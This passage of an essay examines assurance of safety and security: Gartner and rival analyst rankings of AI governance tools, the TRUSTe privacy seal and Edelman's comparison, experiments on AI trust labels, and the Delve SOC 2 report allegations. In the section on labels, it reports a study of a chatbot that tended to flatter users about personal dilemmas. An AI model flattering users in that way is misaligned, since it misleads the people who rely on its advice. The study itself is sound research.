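Organisations with a platform are 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective, even though the software did nothing for them. Gartner may have adjusted for budget, size or the age of the governance programme, but it mentions no adjustment in either release.

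In the November release, organisations that could extend generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report high value from it. Gartner presents this as a practice to adopt, but the value may well have come first, since companies tend to expand a tool after it has proved useful.

Gartner could get better evidence by surveying the same organisations each year and comparing those that bought a platform in the meantime with similar ones that did not. A corporation with 40 subsidiaries could go further and introduce a platform to them in random order. Auditors could then count the AI systems missing from each subsidiary's inventory, plant a few policy violations to see whether they are detected, and time how long staff take to shut down a faulty system. Counting reported incidents would be less reliable, because a good platform may reveal incidents that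 would otherwise go unnoticed.

The survey shows that buyers of these platforms tend to have highly rated governance, whether the rating is their own or someone else's. It cannot show how much of the difference the platforms made. It also doesn't show that they are useless, and a good inventory is unlikely to make governance worse.

### Verdicts on AI developers

Gartner also judges the companies that build AI models. *AI Solution Report* (Valdes, Batchu and Driver, 2025) advised chief information officers to see Anthropic as a top-tier provider, "especially when AI safety is prioritized". The public summary, published on 10 December 2025, includes this advice, but only clients can see the evidence for it.

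Without the evidence, an outsider cannot tell what kind of safety claim this is. The analysts may have compared how models respond to dangerous requests, compared the companies' safety policies, or reported what their clients think of Anthropic. "Especially" implies a comparison with rivals, but the summary does not name them or give their results. Subscribers can check the reasoning, but other readers have to take the claim on trust.

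A month earlier, on 13 November, Gartner had published a guide to generative AI model providers. OpenAI (2025) reproduced the guide's chart, which is labelled "Pilot" and rates 21 companies on features and future potential. Some ratings are based on surveys that the vendors completed, and others on surveys that Gartner completed itself. The eight "Emerging Leaders" were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Alibaba Cloud, IBM and Writer.

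OpenAI wrote that it believed the placement reflected its progress in helping over a million companies "deploy AI safely and at scale". Neither axis is called safety, though the features score might include safety controls. The public abstract of Gartner's *Innovation Guide for Generative AI Model Providers* (2025) presents the charts as a way to navigate a fast-moving market and does not mention safety.

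The May 2026 Magic Quadrant for enterprise AI coding agents is more relevant to AI safety. These agents plan, write and test code with limited supervision, so their mistakes can do real damage. Gartner named Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI as Leaders. According to Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant in Gartner AI Coding*, Gartner required several safety-related features, including human review of an agent's changes, detailed logs, access controls and a guarantee that customers' code won't be used to train base models without approval.

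Such requirements are useful because an agent without logs is very hard to investigate after something goes wrong. Meeting them shows that the controls exist, but not how often an agent introduces a security flaw or how often a tired reviewer approves one. Gartner's advice to buyers was more cautious than its chart. It said organisations should consider these agents only if they could supply good context, enforce security controls at several stages and check outputs automatically at scale. Otherwise, it said, the tools could increase security risk and rework.

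OpenAI (2026) announced that Gartner had recognised its coding agent, Codex, for strengths including governance and sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment). It also quoted its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, on customers asking "how to safely deploy agentic systems at scale". The company said it had significantly improved Codex since the evaluation, with changes that included a new model, GPT-5.5. Gartner's verdict therefore already applied to an older version of the product two days after publication.

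How much of the evidence an outsider can see varies a good deal.

| Report | Open to non-clients | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic report, December 2025 | Short summary, analysts' names | Evidence and any comparison with rivals |
| Model-provider guide, November 2025 | Abstract, and the chart on OpenAI's site | Criteria and survey answers |
| Coding-agent quadrant, May 2026 | Full report, through vendors | Customers' individual accounts |
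| Governance quadrant and companion report, June 2026 | Full reports, through vendors | Customers' individual accounts |

Readers can get the analysis through vendors without paying Gartner, but they become sales leads for those vendors. OpenAI's *Download the Gartner Magic Quadrant* requires readers to complete a form first, and Credo AI and IBM do much the same for the governance report.

### "We believe"

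Vendors' announcements often sound alike because Gartner restricts their wording. Under Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy*, a vendor may say that Gartner named it a Leader, but it must present any claim of "validation" or "evidence" as its own opinion. It cannot describe inclusion as an award or quote what the analysts wrote about its product. If a company breaks these rules, Gartner can ban it from quoting Gartner research for up to three months.

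*Content Compliance Checklist*, a help page by an author identified only as Fred, uses example sentences to show vendors that they may not say they are a Leader "due to our strong focus" on something, but may say "we believe this is due to our strong focus" on it.

Vendors have learned to present Gartner's validation as their own belief. Truyo (2026) wrote "we believe this recognition validates" its vision, among other things, and Credo AI believed that its placement validated what it had argued "from day one". Others were less careful. One Holistic AI page calls the company's placement "an independent validation" and quotes Gartner's praise of its product, while another uses "we believe" and prints the full disclaimer. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* begins a favourable description of IBM's own product with "According to Gartner", which Gartner's policy appears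 to rule out.

Vendors that promote their inclusion in a Gartner publication must print Gartner's disclaimer, which claims much less than the announcement above it. In the disclaimer, Gartner says that it does not endorse any vendor or advise buyers to choose only the highest rated. It calls its publications opinions and disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose. Together, the announcement and the disclaimer show that Gartner has an opinion about the vendor and that any link to safety is the vendor's own claim.

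Many buyers will notice only the names and the word "Leader". The policy limits outright misquotation, and Gartner deserves some credit for that. But Gartner also sells the reprints that vendors need before they can show the chart, so it earns money from the publicity it polices.

Some vendors publicise recognition from Gartner without appearing on its Magic Quadrant chart. Trustible announced that it was "in it from day one" after receiving an honourable mention. In *Modulos Named in Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for AI Governance*, Schawinski (2026) took the recognition as a sign that the company was "building the right thing", though Modulos is not among the 13 vendors on the chart.

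### Forrester and IDC

Gartner's policy also forbids vendors from showing its charts next to those of other analyst firms, so buyers who rely on vendors' marketing are unlikely to see how much the firms disagree.

| | Forrester Wave | IDC MarketScape | Gartner Magic Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Third quarter of 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Vendors | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Main dimensions | Current offering, strategy | Current capabilities, strategy for the next three to five years | Ability to execute, completeness of vision |
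| Leaders | Credo AI, IBM | IBM, Microsoft, Databricks and Dataiku, among others | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |

IBM is a Leader in the Gartner, Forrester and IDC rankings. Credo AI, which led Forrester's ranking, is in the lower part of Gartner's Visionaries quadrant. IDC ranks Microsoft, Databricks and Dataiku as Leaders, but none of them is among Gartner's 13 vendors.

Entry rules explain part of this. According to Spotlight's summary of the report, *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025*, Forrester required vendors to have "mindshare", meaning that its enterprise clients mentioned them often. Forrester left out ModelOp and OneTrust partly because they lacked it, and also found OneTrust's product incomplete. Gartner named both companies Visionaries a year later. Mindshare is a reasonable way to pick vendors that buyers are already considering, but it favours well-known vendors,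 and appearing in rankings may make a vendor better known.

*IDC MarketScape* (Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy, 2025) required vendors to have at least 25 customers and to do business in North America and one other region. Their platforms had to cover traditional machine learning, generative AI and AI agents, but features still on a vendor's 2025 road map counted. IDC drew on surveys and interviews with vendors, public information and users' experiences, and based its weights partly on interviews and surveys of buyers.

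Forrester came closest to scoring AI behaviour. Credo AI reports that it received top marks for "AI Quality and Testing Workflows", one of Forrester's 19 criteria. Judging by its name, this criterion covers how well the tool organises testing rather than how the tested models perform.

IDC's profile of Microsoft blurs the difference between the product and the company. It describes Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which applies the company's internal standards, as the platform's "organizational backbone", but customers who buy the software don't get that office. The ranking assessed governance software, yet Microsoft then said it believed the ranking highlighted the company's own commitment to making AI "safe, responsible, and enterprise-ready".

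It is hard to tell which ranking is right. The firms assessed the products at different dates, and products in a young market change quickly. They also defined the market differently and had different clients in mind. IBM's consistent success may reflect a strong product, or the advantages that a large, familiar company has with every analyst. The disagreements do show that "Leader" is not a measurement that any competent assessor would reproduce.

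### The case for ranking governance tools

Someone still has to compare these products, because a hospital cannot try out a hundred platforms and the vendors' own descriptions sound much the same. In the companion report, as quoted by Holistic AI, Gartner warned that "few products meet the comprehensive needs of enterprise-level AI governance leaders". A salesperson is unlikely to give buyers this warning, which could save them from an expensive mistake.

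Inventories and records also contribute to safety, though they don't measure it. If a developer discovers that one of its models gives wrong drug doses, a hospital can't switch that model off until it knows which departments use it. Staff often adopt AI tools without telling anyone, and ordinary software may gain AI features in an update, so a list kept by hand soon goes out of date. An audit trail also makes it easier to trace a harm to the system and decision that caused it.

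These benefits depend on whether the platform finds unregistered AI tools and blocks rule violations, and a buyer can test both on a small scale. Before signing a contract, the hospital could set up ten unregistered AI tools on its own network, write five rules and have staff try to break each one. A platform that finds nine of the tools and stops every violation is a better purchase than one that finds four, wherever their makers appear on the chart. Analyst firms could run the same test on every product they rank and publish the results.

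## The TRUSTe privacy seal

Privacy seals on websites are an older kind of certificate, and an economist has compared them with independent tests of the sites that carried them. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which began as a non-profit in California in 1997. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was threatening regulation, and TRUSTe's founding companies preferred private certification. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy.

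### What TRUSTe asked of a site

To display the seal, a site paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year. It had to disclose what personal information it collected and how it used that information, certify its own practices, and accept complaints through TRUSTe's "Watchdog" process. According to Edelman, TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. Some of its later rules repeated existing obligations, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications.

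Maxmoolah.com was one of the sites that kept the seal while sending people huge amounts of email. It offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of its partners' offers, and its privacy policy let it share their email addresses. A test address entered there received 485 emails a week. Edelman notes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the site held the seal for at least 13 months.

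TRUSTe rarely punished the sites it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a site to change anything. Its fact sheet reported two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe (2006) said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public removal of Gratis Internet, but this claim is hard to reconcile with its own complaint reports. TRUSTe had cleared Gratis after an investigation in 2004. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, in violation of its privacy policy.

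### Edelman's comparison

Edelman took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

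He matched SiteAdvisor's results for about half a million popular sites against the member lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnline, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

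The counts are the same in the study's first version (2006) and its published version (2009). Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so by Edelman's rule it was a reason to trust a site less.

The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether an address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's clients also tended to run complex sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than simple ones. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant. His coefficients imply that roughly 7% of such sites with a seal were untrustworthy, against about 5% of those without one.

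TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of 1,467 were in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 2006 figure is below 5.4% apparently because it covers TRUSTe's whole list, including less popular sites.) However, Edelman judged the older lists by how the sites behaved years later and may have missed bad sites that had since closed, which would make the early lists look more trustworthy than they were.

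In a 2006 draft, Edelman found a similar pattern in search advertising, where sites also pay for prominence. Google's top ten advertisements led to untrustworthy sites 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for its top ten ordinary results.

BBBOnline was harder to get into. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. Local staff evaluated applicants, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnline's method looks better, but Edelman's figures are weak evidence that it worked. At the general rate of 2.5%, about seven of BBBOnline's 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and three or fewer would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. Among complex sites, those with BBBOnline's seal did worse than the rest, though that difference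 wasn't statistically significant either.

The stricter review also limited BBBOnline's size. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. The two certifiers charged similar maximum fees, so BBBOnline did more work for about the same money.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe called its process rigorous. It said that an average of 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website.

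The 12% failure rate is weak evidence that TRUSTe's review caught untrustworthy sites, because TRUSTe did not say why applicants failed. Suppose 1,000 sites applied and TRUSTe certified 880. At Edelman's rate of 5.4%, about 48 of the 880 were untrustworthy. If we generously assume that all 120 rejected sites were untrustworthy too, TRUSTe caught 120 out of 168, or 71%. Certified sites would still be untrustworthy at twice the rate of the rest of the web, because 17% of applicants were untrustworthy to begin with. But if the 120 failed because they never finished their paperwork, the review may have caught hardly any untrustworthy sites.

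The changes TRUSTe required are a better argument, because Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, and his figures would not show whether TRUSTe had improved its own clients. But TRUSTe did not describe the changes, even in general terms, so they could have ranged from rewording a sentence in a privacy policy to ending the sale of addresses.

TRUSTe also responded to the four companies Edelman had named as examples. It said that two had left the programme and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never been certified and was on the customer list by mistake. The fourth, Webhancer, made tracking software and would have to submit it to a new certification programme. Edelman replied that TRUSTe should never have certified such companies, and that some of the mistaken listings had lasted at least 17 months.

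TRUSTe's strongest objection was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for spyware, excessive email and links to other bad sites. TRUSTe's website rules did not restrict any of these. TRUSTe checked privacy policies, which SiteAdvisor did not examine. Edelman's figures therefore don't show that TRUSTe's clients broke its rules or their own policies.

He answered that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice anyway. By that standard, SiteAdvisor was a fair test of how useful the seal was to visitors, but not of whether TRUSTe did what it had promised. The boundary was also odd, because software that secretly records which websites a person visits is a privacy problem by any ordinary definition. A reader signing as Lampie complained under TRUSTe's reply that TRUSTe had let off Microsoft, Apple and RealNetworks because the data had passed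 through software rather than a website.

Direct evidence on privacy policies is mixed. Edelman cites a study by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. Jamal, Maier and Sunder studied 34 well-known sites and found that certifications tended to deliver what they promised. Well-known companies have more to lose from breaking a promise, so their record is weak evidence about TRUSTe's more obscure clients.

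### The missed annual reviews

TRUSTe had also promised to recertify its clients every year. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If TRUSTe had about 1,550 clients throughout that period, as it did in January 2006, it missed roughly one review in ten. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed companies had broken the rules.

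The complaint also covered TRUSTe's description of itself. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, but some clients' privacy policies continued to call it a non-profit until the autumn of 2013. TRUSTe had written that wording and kept recertifying clients who had not updated it.

TRUSTe settled in November 2014 and paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status and requires it to keep detailed records on its certification of children's sites for ten years. The Center for Digital Democracy and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood had asked for stronger terms but did not get them.

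### Whether seals sell

When the FTC announced the settlement, it said that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). The best evidence for this comes from a large seal provider, which ran randomised experiments on real shoppers and gave researchers the data. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer and found that shoppers were more likely to buy when they saw the seal. The provider had an interest in that result, but random assignment makes it hard to dismiss.

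Both groups saw the same retailer, so it was equally trustworthy in each, and the extra purchases came entirely from what shoppers inferred from the seal. They may have been right to infer it, if the provider had checked the retailer properly, but they would presumably have reacted the same way if it hadn't.

Seals also seem to work best on people who know least about the seller. *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) analyzed more than 250,000 transactions at 493 retailers and found that seals had larger effects for small retailers and new shoppers. Displaying more than two seals could reduce purchases.

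Edelman's 2006 draft includes a simple model of when a site should pay for a seal:

n × π × p × r > c

Here n is the number of visitors a year, π the profit on each sale, p the share of visitors who trust the seal, r the increase in their chance of buying, and c the cost of the seal. Suppose a site has 200,000 visitors a year and makes a profit of $5 a sale. If half its visitors trust the seal and it makes them two percentage points more likely to buy, the seal adds 200,000 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = $10,000 a year in profit, which is more than TRUSTe's highest fee.

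The left side of the inequality does not depend on whether the site is honest. A certifier can make honesty matter only through c, by setting rules that are easy for honest sites to follow but hard for dishonest ones. When the rules mostly require disclosure, as TRUSTe's did, c is low for nearly every site.

Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024, *Why so skeptical?*) found in an online experiment with 757 participants that people grew sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical participants suspected the website of trying to manipulate them, mistrusted it more and felt less protected. A discredited seal can therefore hurt the companies that display it, including honest ones.

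This disciplines certifiers only if people can tell good seals from bad, and many can't. Amtivo, a certification company, showed people in Britain ten real trust marks and three it had invented, and reported that about one in three were fooled by the fakes. Amtivo profits from concern about false marks, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### Labels on AI products

People respond to labels on AI much as they do to seals on websites, at least in studies of imaginary products. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a "Trustworthy AI" certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. A label that listed principles of trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one. The researchers recruited only 128 participants for the first experiment, through social media and direct messages, and most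 lived in Germany.

Seeing a labelled system also made participants trust an unlabelled one less. If careless AI developers were more likely to seek such a label than careful ones, as happened with TRUSTe's seal, this loss of trust would steer users away from the safer products.

Other studies suggest that labels have limits. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about model performance were harder to address. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people based their trust mainly on the authority responsible and their own experience of AI systems.

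Experience can outweigh much better evidence. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through a financial adviser. Depending on the group, this was an automated adviser with no assurance, an automated adviser certified by a reliable agency, an automated adviser with a mathematical proof that it would take their preferences into account, or a certified human adviser. The type of assurance made almost no difference to trust, although participants tended to hand over more money to the adviser with the proof.

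Participants' trust changed substantially when the researchers then told them whether their investment had succeeded or failed. A single result may be mostly luck, whereas a proof of this kind covers every possible input. People can evidently undervalue good evidence of trustworthiness as well as overvalue poor evidence. These results may differ from de Almeida and colleagues' because the products and labels were different. Tausch and colleagues also mention earlier work suggesting that labels raise trust only in systems that people don't already trust much.

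People's stated views of a system may also differ from how they respond to it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label identifying the chatbot only as an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about the flattery lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A label that raises trust might likewise change what people say about an AI system more than what they do with its answers. Experiments based on stated intentions cannot detect this difference.

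## The Delve allegations and SOC 2 security reports

TRUSTe relied mainly on what website owners said about their own sites. A SOC 2 report should be more credible, because a licensed accountant has to test a company's security controls before giving an opinion on them. Large businesses often ask software suppliers for one before signing a contract. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance, of writing the accountants' conclusions itself for hundreds of clients, many of them AI companies. Delve denies this.

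### How an accountant should produce the report

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the standards for SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The report is an accountant's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. She said it is not a certification, though some vendors sell it as one.

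The company begins by describing its system and listing its controls, such as a rule that people lose access to customer data on the day they leave. The accountant then tests the controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. To test the rule about leavers, the accountant might take a sample of people who left during those months and check when the company closed their accounts. Even an honest clean report can miss failures. If the company had failed to close 5% of leavers' accounts on time and the accountant checked 25 leavers, there would be a 28% chance of finding no failures.

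None of the five subjects covers how an AI model behaves. An accountant examining a chatbot company may check who can read customers' conversations and whether the backups work without asking the chatbot any questions. Security is only one part of AI safety, and the AICPA addresses other risks separately. Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) that the AICPA had teamed up with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer assurance on the business risks of AI systems and agents.

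### What DeepDelver alleges

In December 2025, several hundred Delve clients received an email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. Delve's chief executive admitted the exposure and blamed it on human error, but said the email's claims of fraud were false. Some of the clients shared information with each other and published *Delve* (2026) under the name DeepDelver. It analyzes 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports.

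They searched the 494 reports for one clumsily worded sentence about endpoint security and found it in 493. They also found an ungrammatical sentence about policies in 492. This is good evidence of a shared template. Their best-known claim, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, is based on the first count, which doesn't measure how alike the reports were as a whole.

The test results are more damaging. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and all 259 left out the same verb. They also all reported no significant changes to people or roles and no lost customers. DeepDelver concedes that 250 companies might get through three months without a breach, but the claim about customers is much harder to believe. Even if each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer, the chance that all 259 kept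 every customer would be 0.98^259, or about 0.5%.

Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client had supplied a description of its business. In one apparent test entry, someone had typed "g" into nearly every field, and the document still included an independent auditor's report.

| Part of the report | Who should write it | Who wrote it, according to DeepDelver |
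|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The accountant | Delve |
| Management's assertion | The company, often from the auditor's template | Delve, for the client to sign |
| Description of the system | The company | Delve, apart from a few paragraphs and diagrams |
| List of controls | The company, often with an adviser | Delve |
| Tests and results | The accountant | Delve |

DeepDelver also accuses Delve of inventing evidence. The writer says their company accepted ready-made minutes of a board meeting that never took place, along with ten standard risks and prepared responses to three imaginary security incidents. The writer also says Delve marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for some employees who had done nothing, and that the writer's company could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had started work on them.

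If the accountants later replaced the draft conclusions with their own, the drafts were sloppy but did little harm. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of one client, Ziina, and found that the only change was a digital signature from the audit firm, Accorp. The group says the same of the other companies in the spreadsheet. It has posted the leaked drafts online, so anyone who has a final report can repeat the comparison.

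DeepDelver overstates its case in places. Its introduction says that Delve produced identical reports for all its clients, including Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building software. But it later says that a different audit firm, Prescient, examined Lovable and wrote tests and conclusions that seem specific to the company. It also puts a lot of effort into showing that the main audit firms operate from India rather than the United States. That matters if Delve told clients otherwise, but an accountant's location doesn't show whether the accountant tested anything.

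### Delve's answer

Delve says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue reports. By its account, it collects evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve says similar wording is normal because companies adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, and that the auditors supply the templates. It also says the board minutes and policies were starting points that customers were responsible for correcting.

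Shared standards can explain why hundreds of companies have the same list of controls, and even the same tests, but not why the tests had the same results. Delve's response does not address the results that DeepDelver found in unfinished drafts.

Delve has a stronger defense on the minutes and policies. DeepDelver's writer knew their company's policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because nobody had time to rewrite them. Whether Delve shares the blame depends on what it told its customers. According to DeepDelver, Delve's staff recommended accepting the default text.

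### What investors, customers and accountants did

Delve had raised $32 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Insight appeared to have deleted posts about its investment, though the main post later reappeared. Y Combinator, the accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve's chief operating officer said the two had "parted ways", while The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) says Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve. Three AI companies, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

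Delve repeated its denial and offered customers a free second audit and a free penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. It also moved its conversations with auditors into channels that customers can read. If most customers passed the second audit without changing anything, that would be evidence that the original reports were right about those customers, however Delve and its auditors had produced the reports.

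The AICPA responded without naming Delve. Accounting firms in its peer review programme have another firm check their work once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that where the risk seems high, reviewers may now examine about five files from different partners and look for risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that are identical across them. A firm that fails may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its work.

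A reviewer who sees only one report cannot detect copying between reports. Comparing five makes detection far more likely, though not certain. If 30% of a firm's reports come from one template, five chosen at random would include at least two of them 47% of the time. If 90% do, the five would almost always include at least two.

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. It is inviting comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026), and in November it proposed changes to how companies describe their systems (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). DeepDelver's claims remain allegations until a court, a regulator or a state accountancy board tests them, and neither a consultation nor an investor's exit is a finding against Delve.

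### Why so few people objected

DeepDelver's writer is candid that their company, a Delve customer, wanted a report so that it could sell to large businesses. Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor, and added an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (the international standard for managing information security) and a 200-hour penetration test. The writer noticed warning signs but reasoned that if Delve was good enough for Lovable, it must be doing something right. After the report arrived, the writer says, "we kept our mouths shut" while Delve's software used the company's inaccurate policies to answer security questionnaires from prospective buyers.

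The customer was the first to see the invented meeting minutes, but complaining would have put its own sales at risk. Complaining would also have meant doing the compliance work properly, which the customer had paid to avoid. According to DeepDelver, Delve promised compliance for ten hours of the customer's time instead of hundreds.

Other platforms also advertise fast results. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published the month before DeepDelver's article, describes dozens of vendors, some of which promise results in weeks or even hours. Good software can legitimately save time by collecting evidence directly from a company's systems, so nobody has to send screenshots. But it doesn't shorten the observation period for a Type II report, and an accountant still has to decide what the evidence means.

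Audit firms could have stopped the process by refusing to sign. But the company under examination normally pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. A platform that refers clients makes that conflict worse, because an auditor who is too strict may lose all of the platform's business rather than one client's. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about relying on one platform for referrals, letting it set their fees as part of a package, and accepting its deadlines. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients went to Accorp or its associate Gradient over six months. A director of Gradient offered the writer a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for less than $2,000 together, which would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work at $100 an hour.

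A bad report can harm other companies as well as the auditor. KPMG, itself an audit firm, points out that when an auditor loses its independence, the company it audited is left with a report nobody trusts. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable.

Buyers had the best reason to check SOC 2 reports, and some did. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, procurement teams usually demand the report, receive it and move on. DeepDelver's writer met many buyers like that, but others asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. The writer's company had never had a penetration test, and its risk assessment was Delve's standard one. It lost several deals while buyers waited for answers.

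Some checks require no technical knowledge. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, said its report covered all five SOC 2 subjects, but according to DeepDelver, the auditor tested only security. A buyer could have checked this by comparing the subjects listed at the front of the report with the tests described later.

Other signs appear only when someone compares several reports. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a buyer will probably see one from each supplier and have little reason to compare them. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy in February that with template reports "you can compare any five" and find that only the logo differs. Schellman competes for this work and gains when buyers distrust cheap reports, but DeepDelver's files fit his description.

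### AI companies and security failures

According to DeepDelver, Delve's clients included the AI companies Lovable, Bland, Cluely and Browser Use. Customers may trust these companies with recorded calls, source code or business documents. A company with a worthless report may still have good security. Duos Edge, for example, described many protective measures that DeepDelver thought were real, though Duos Edge's auditor had not tested them.

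One account does connect an AI company's breach to a bad report. Mercor supplies data to several competing AI developers. On 1 April 2026, Lisa Gill filed a class action alleging that Mercor had failed to maintain basic cybersecurity. In the headline of its blog post *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, the vendor Captain Compliance blames Mercor's trust in a "fraudulent compliance startup" for exposing 40,000 people to hackers.

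The link between the report and the breach is so far an assumption. To show it, someone would have to identify the weakness the attackers used, find a control in the report that should have covered it, and have reason to think that an honest auditor would have caught the problem and that the company would then have fixed it in time. Gill's allegation about Mercor's own protections could be true even if the company's compliance paperwork had been perfect.

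### Do security reports go with fewer breaches?

Pawlicki argues that companies without working controls risk an expensive breach, so a proper examination benefits them as well as their customers. This is plausible, but she offers no breach figures. Comparing breach rates at companies with and without a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would have the same problem as Gartner's survey of governance platforms, because careful companies may be more likely to seek one. Companies with a report may also be larger and hold more valuable data, which attracts attackers and would make the report look less useful than it is.

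Better security can even raise the number of known breaches. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 companies with a SOC 2 report suffer a breach in a year, compared with 60 of 1,000 without one. If the companies with a report detect 90% of their breaches and the others detect 50%, there will be 36 known breaches in the safer group and 30 in the other.

Template reports would make the comparison even less accurate. Suppose a genuine examination cut the yearly risk of a breach from 6% to 3%, but a third of all reports were templates that did nothing to reduce it. Companies with a report would then have an average risk of 4%, so a researcher would find that reports cut the risk by a third, even though genuine examinations cut it by half.

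A more convincing study would track companies before and after their first report and compare them with similar companies that didn't have one yet. It would count breaches that outsiders discovered, for instance when stolen data appeared for sale, so that the count depended less on how closely each company looked for breaches. It would also separate the reports by audit firm. If clients of firms that reuse the same test results had as many breaches after their reports as before, while clients of other firms had fewer, the testing would probably be the reason for the drop.

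## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the consultancies around them

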